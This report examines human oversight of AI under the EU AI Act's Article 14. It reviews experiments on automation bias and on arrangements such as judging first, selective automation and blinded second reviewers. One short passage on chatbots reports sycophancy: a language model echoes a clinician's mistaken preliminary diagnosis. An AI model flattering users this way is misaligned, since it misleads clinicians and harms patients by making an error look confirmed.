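Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

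These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that the Council approved in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

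The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them.

However, Article 14's requirements on automation bias include little that an employer could measure. It does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, or require anyone to test them with seeded errors. Awareness alone is also a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias did not reduce their omission errors.

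## Arranging the work so that overseers keep checking

Employers can also change when overseers see the AI's answer, what else they see and how much they have to check, without paying or penalizing anyone. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides methods for reducing overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. A lighter or better organized workload could help too.

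### Judging first

If overseers have to record an answer before seeing the AI's, they must at least look at the case. They should also notice when the AI's answer differs from theirs and want to know why. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such methods to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules requiring doctors to consider another diagnosis before accepting one.

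Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provided early support in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

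When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion chose the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent under the other three arrangements combined. They chose the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent under those arrangements and 49 percent without AI. The delays therefore restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

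Over all the meals, however, the delays made no difference to accuracy (57 percent correct compared with 56 percent). These figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to answer first, wait or click were right about 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the others, so they resisted good advice as well as bad. The experiment found no clear difference among the three arrangements, so it does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

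### A trial with an AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the practice of judging first, before seeing the AI's answer, with 48 participants. They call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

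Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again before deciding.

Accuracy fell from 81 percent on the first ten recordings to 58 percent on the last ten. On the last ten, physicians who judged first were right 52 percent of the time, and the others were right 65 percent of the time. That 13-point gap alone could be chance, since its margin of error is about 14 points. But over all 40 recordings, the groups' results diverged by more than chance would explain (p = 0.037). A large benefit from judging first is very unlikely.

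The physicians who judged first gave initial answers that did not get clearly worse as the AI failed, even with the mismatched pictures. So they had often made the effort to check and recorded the right answer, but then replaced it with the AI's wrong one because they did not trust their own judgment.

This may be because physicians' confidence in their initial answers had clearly fallen by the third set of recordings, while their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a related pattern in 206 cases where people's first answers differed from an AI's. Each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42 percent.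 For example, someone with a 50 percent chance of switching would have a 37 percent chance if they were one point more confident.

Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether it had changed. A real malfunction could be subtler, and physicians at work would have less time to notice it. They would also have more information about the patient, which might help.

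### When people stick to their first answer

Judging first had the opposite effect on the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Nineteen radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60 percent likely. Eleven saw the flags immediately, and eight made their own diagnosis first. After seeing the flags, those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgments, or 5 percent of those that differed from the AI's.

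The flags strongly influenced the radiologists who saw them immediately. These radiologists identified 20 percent of findings just below the AI's threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the flags identified 25 and 40 percent. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not measurably slow the work.

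On findings where experts usually agree, participants who judged first were slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 percent compared with 62) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94 percent compared with 96). Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups, and lower than the AI's. With only 19 participants, the experiment could not detect small differences.

Confidence could explain why these radiologists kept their answers while the physicians in the heart-sound trial gave theirs up. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, whereas the physicians rated their skill at listening to hearts as only average. Judging first may therefore suit experts who are good at the task, if they stay willing to change their minds. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions helped doctors considerably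 when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but very little when given afterward.

Late advice can still help people find something they missed. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). The alert in the German screening study worked similarly.

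If the AI is a chatbot, overseers should also avoid telling it their initial answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's mistaken preliminary diagnosis can lead the model to make the same mistake, and the agreement then looks like confirmation. The paper suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgments independently, but does not test this.

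### Using first answers to detect a failing AI

Having overseers record their own answer before they see the AI's gives the employer useful data, even if it does not improve decisions. Without that first answer, the employer cannot distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, a measure of how often people abandon their initial answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers measure how far people move toward the AI's advice. A radiologist who first measures a growth at 10 millimeters, sees the AI's estimate of 20 and settles on 15 has moved halfway.

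Comparing physicians' first answers with the AI's can also show that the AI is getting worse. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, their first answers will agree with it in 70 percent of cases. Agreement falls to 55 percent if the AI's accuracy drops to 60 percent, and to 25 percent if the AI is always wrong.

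After ten cases, one physician could not tell whether a drop from 70 to 55 percent was due to chance, but a hospital that pooled the answers of 24 physicians could. Final answers would be less useful for this because they hide the disagreement when a physician switches to the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

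### Changing what overseers see

An AI can give overseers evidence without a verdict, so that they have to reach their own. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, search results and quotes helped people without making them follow the AI's errors, but adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts led people to follow those errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) similarly found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when making decisions about tutoring, while highlighting parts of the text had no clear effect.

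However, showing people the evidence behind an AI's verdict does not always protect them when the verdict is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with 457 American clinicians. Biased AI predictions reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore it.

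Evidence is most useful when overseers can quickly check it against a source. Bihorac describes one of the errors planted in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues. The patient had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens muscles. The AI instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case file. If the system had linked each result it cited to its place in the file, the missing test would have been easy to spot.

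Overseers could also read the strongest argument for each option. This should help most when the advice would otherwise be one-sided, as it was for the analysts in Anthropic's trial. But when Jain and colleagues showed raters arguments for both answers, the raters did not become more accurate, possibly because there was too much to read.

Another approach is to tell overseers how certain the AI is, so that they can concentrate on doubtful cases. Buçinca and colleagues tried this by showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and found it no better than showing an explanation alone. Stated confidence also becomes misleading when an AI malfunctions. If the AI reports 95 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time, overseers will put the least effort into cases that urgently need a check. It would be better to show them the AI's accuracy on recent cases with known answers.

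Little evidence supports making the AI's advice deliberately coarser. Agarwal and colleagues' three-level assessments were no better than exact ones. Coarser advice also leads people to treat two nearly identical cases very differently if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as the veterinary radiologists' reactions to the AI's flags show.

### Giving overseers less to check

Duke Health's *Comment* on a paper about overseeing medical AI lists time to assess the AI's outputs as a condition for meaningful oversight. An overseer who gets 120 approval requests an hour has 30 seconds for each. If the system asks only about the 12 actions hardest to undo, the overseer has five minutes for each. This is risky because somebody has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and nobody will check those.

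Selective automation can also use a separate prediction of the AI's errors instead of the AI's own confidence. For example, *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI* tested two systems that estimate from ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. On unusual or noisy images, these systems tended to give values in the normal range regardless of the patient's condition. The researchers improved the estimates by having the system abstain on records where it was likely to be wrong.

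Selective automation saves time and also makes errors more common among the items people check. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 items and sends people the 200 items it is least sure about, which include 16 of the errors. Errors then make up 8 percent of what people see instead of 2 percent. Suppose also that people miss 30 percent of errors at the lower rate and 16 percent at the higher one, roughly as in Wolfe's experiments. If they read everything, six errors would remain. If they read only the 200 doubtful items, between six and seven would remain, including the four they never saw, but they would have read only a fifth of the items.

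Employers can find errors in the automated cases by checking a random sample. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes Price's proposal that regulators test how medical AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, and that experts spot-check random samples after release. This would reduce the need for a busy doctor to catch every error, but sampling finds patterns of errors and will not protect most of the patients affected.

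#### Separate time for checking

Overseers may also do better if checking is their only task for a while. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight experiment, complacency disappeared when people only had to monitor. An employer could therefore set aside short periods for checking and rotate people between that and other work. Rotation should help with fatigue and lapses of attention, but even rested people miss more errors when errors are rare.

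#### Practice without AI

Regular work without AI is the obvious way to maintain skill, but it is unclear from the colonoscopy evidence how much skill experts lose and how much practice they need. Practicing without AI on current cases can also deprive patients of its help. In the German screening study, AI support was associated with about one more detected cancer per 1,000 women, so a center that read 1,000 examinations without AI for practice might miss one cancer it would otherwise have detected. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes avoids this risk and gives experts immediate feedback.

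### Why two reviewers may each relax

A second reviewer can find errors that the first one missed. If each finds 70 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 91 percent. But each reviewer's check then changes the result only for the 30 percent of errors that the other misses, so checking may no longer seem worth the effort.

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a team than alone. It is more common when nobody can identify each person's contribution, when team members' work overlaps and when a partner is good at the job. All three conditions can apply when two colleagues check the work of a reliable AI.

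In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) looked for social loafing in people working with a robot. They had 42 students inspect 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. The pictures were blurred, and students moved a small window over them to inspect them, which let the researchers record where they looked. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot had supposedly already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the experiment, but then it missed five defects.

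Students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups still uncovered about 90 percent of each image and took about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, an employer who measured only reading time or eye movements would have missed the problem.

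This evidence is borderline, however. The paper reports a p-value of 0.029, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. The students had also signed up separately for a study with a robot or one without, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rarity of unmarked defects could explain the result equally well as social loafing. The students with the robot had found no unmarked defects in the first 240 images because there were none, which may have made them require stronger evidence before reporting one.

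#### Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested pairs of people on a search task that resembled reading mammograms. In the first experiment, the second reviewer could not see what the first had found. Neither partner put in less effort than people working alone, and together they found 71 percent of the targets, compared with 40 percent for a single person.

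In the second experiment, second reviewers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The researchers had scripted these marks to be correct for three quarters of the images and to disappear for the remaining quarter. The table shows the targets found in that quarter, and average times and false alarms for the whole experiment.

| Reviewer | Seconds per image | Targets found (of 9) | False alarms |
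|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two, seeing marks | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Both partners combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second reviewers spent less time than first reviewers, but not clearly less than people working alone. The pairs found 67 percent of the targets in the last quarter, almost as many as the pairs in the first experiment, so hiding the first verdict made little difference to the combined result. The comparison is imperfect, though, because second reviewers never saw their partner's real marks.

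Loafing was more serious in an earlier simulation of chemical production that Cymek describes, in which people had to do three tasks at once. Second reviewers who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked substantially less than people working alone, while those who did not see the verdicts checked as much as people working alone. Pairs still found more problems than individuals in both arrangements. Loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer, since two people who each find 45 percent of errors will together find about as many as one careful person who finds 70 percent.

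Second reviewers don't always help. In two aviation studies that Cymek cites, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. If the first reviewer used an AI, the employer also has to hide the AI's answer from the second reviewer, at least until the second reviewer has judged the case. Otherwise the two opinions will not be independent.

### Making oversight work more meaningful

Overseers may check more willingly if the work seems worth doing. In the grading workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran, participants had better experiences when they looked for errors typical of the AI, concentrated on borderline grades or chose answers they enjoyed grading. They wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI decides, contribute something meaningful and have contact with other overseers. The researchers used these wishes and theories of job design to develop 12 recommendations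 for oversight software.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. Halfway through, the tutors described the task as repetitive and said they could not tell whether their comments changed anything.

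The researchers responded by adding software features that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, receive feedback on their own comments and send messages to students. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Tutors most liked choosing which conversations to read and discussing them with colleagues. After the changes, seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher, which covered how well they understood their task and its effects. But the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, and they rated the workload as somewhat less tolerable than before. Some also noticed that they had judged similar behavior in opposite ways. Better software could reveal such disagreements, but someone still had to decide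 how the assistant should behave.

These studies measured how people experienced oversight, not how many errors they caught. The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, with no comparison group. Some of the features could reduce the number of errors found. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and the required reviews would have covered at most about a fifth of them. If tutors choose the most interesting conversations, they may miss errors in the dull ones. An employer could let overseers choose part of their work and assign the rest at random.

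### What the arrangements cost in time

The arrangements address different losses, and some of them save time.

| Arrangement | Main loss it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Effort and independence | No measurable increase for veterinary radiologists, possibly more elsewhere |
| A 30-second wait before the AI's answer | Effort | 50 minutes per 100 items |
| Evidence without a verdict | Independence | More reading for each item |
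| The best case for each side | Independence | Often the most reading |
| Fewer requests or selective automation | Attention | Saves time, more than half in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment |
| Separate periods for checking, with rotation | Attention | Mainly time for handovers |
| Practice without AI | Skill | About 2 percent of working time for half a day a month |
| A second reviewer who has seen no verdict | Independence | About twice the reading time |

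Employers can use the time one arrangement saves to add another. In the earlier example, selective automation left people with 200 of 1,000 items to read. Two people could each review all 200 separately, and their combined time would be two fifths of what one person would need to read all 1,000. If each missed 16 percent of the errors and their misses were unrelated, fewer than one of the 16 errors in those 200 items would get past both. Including the four errors in the automated items, between four and five would remain, compared with six if one person read everything.
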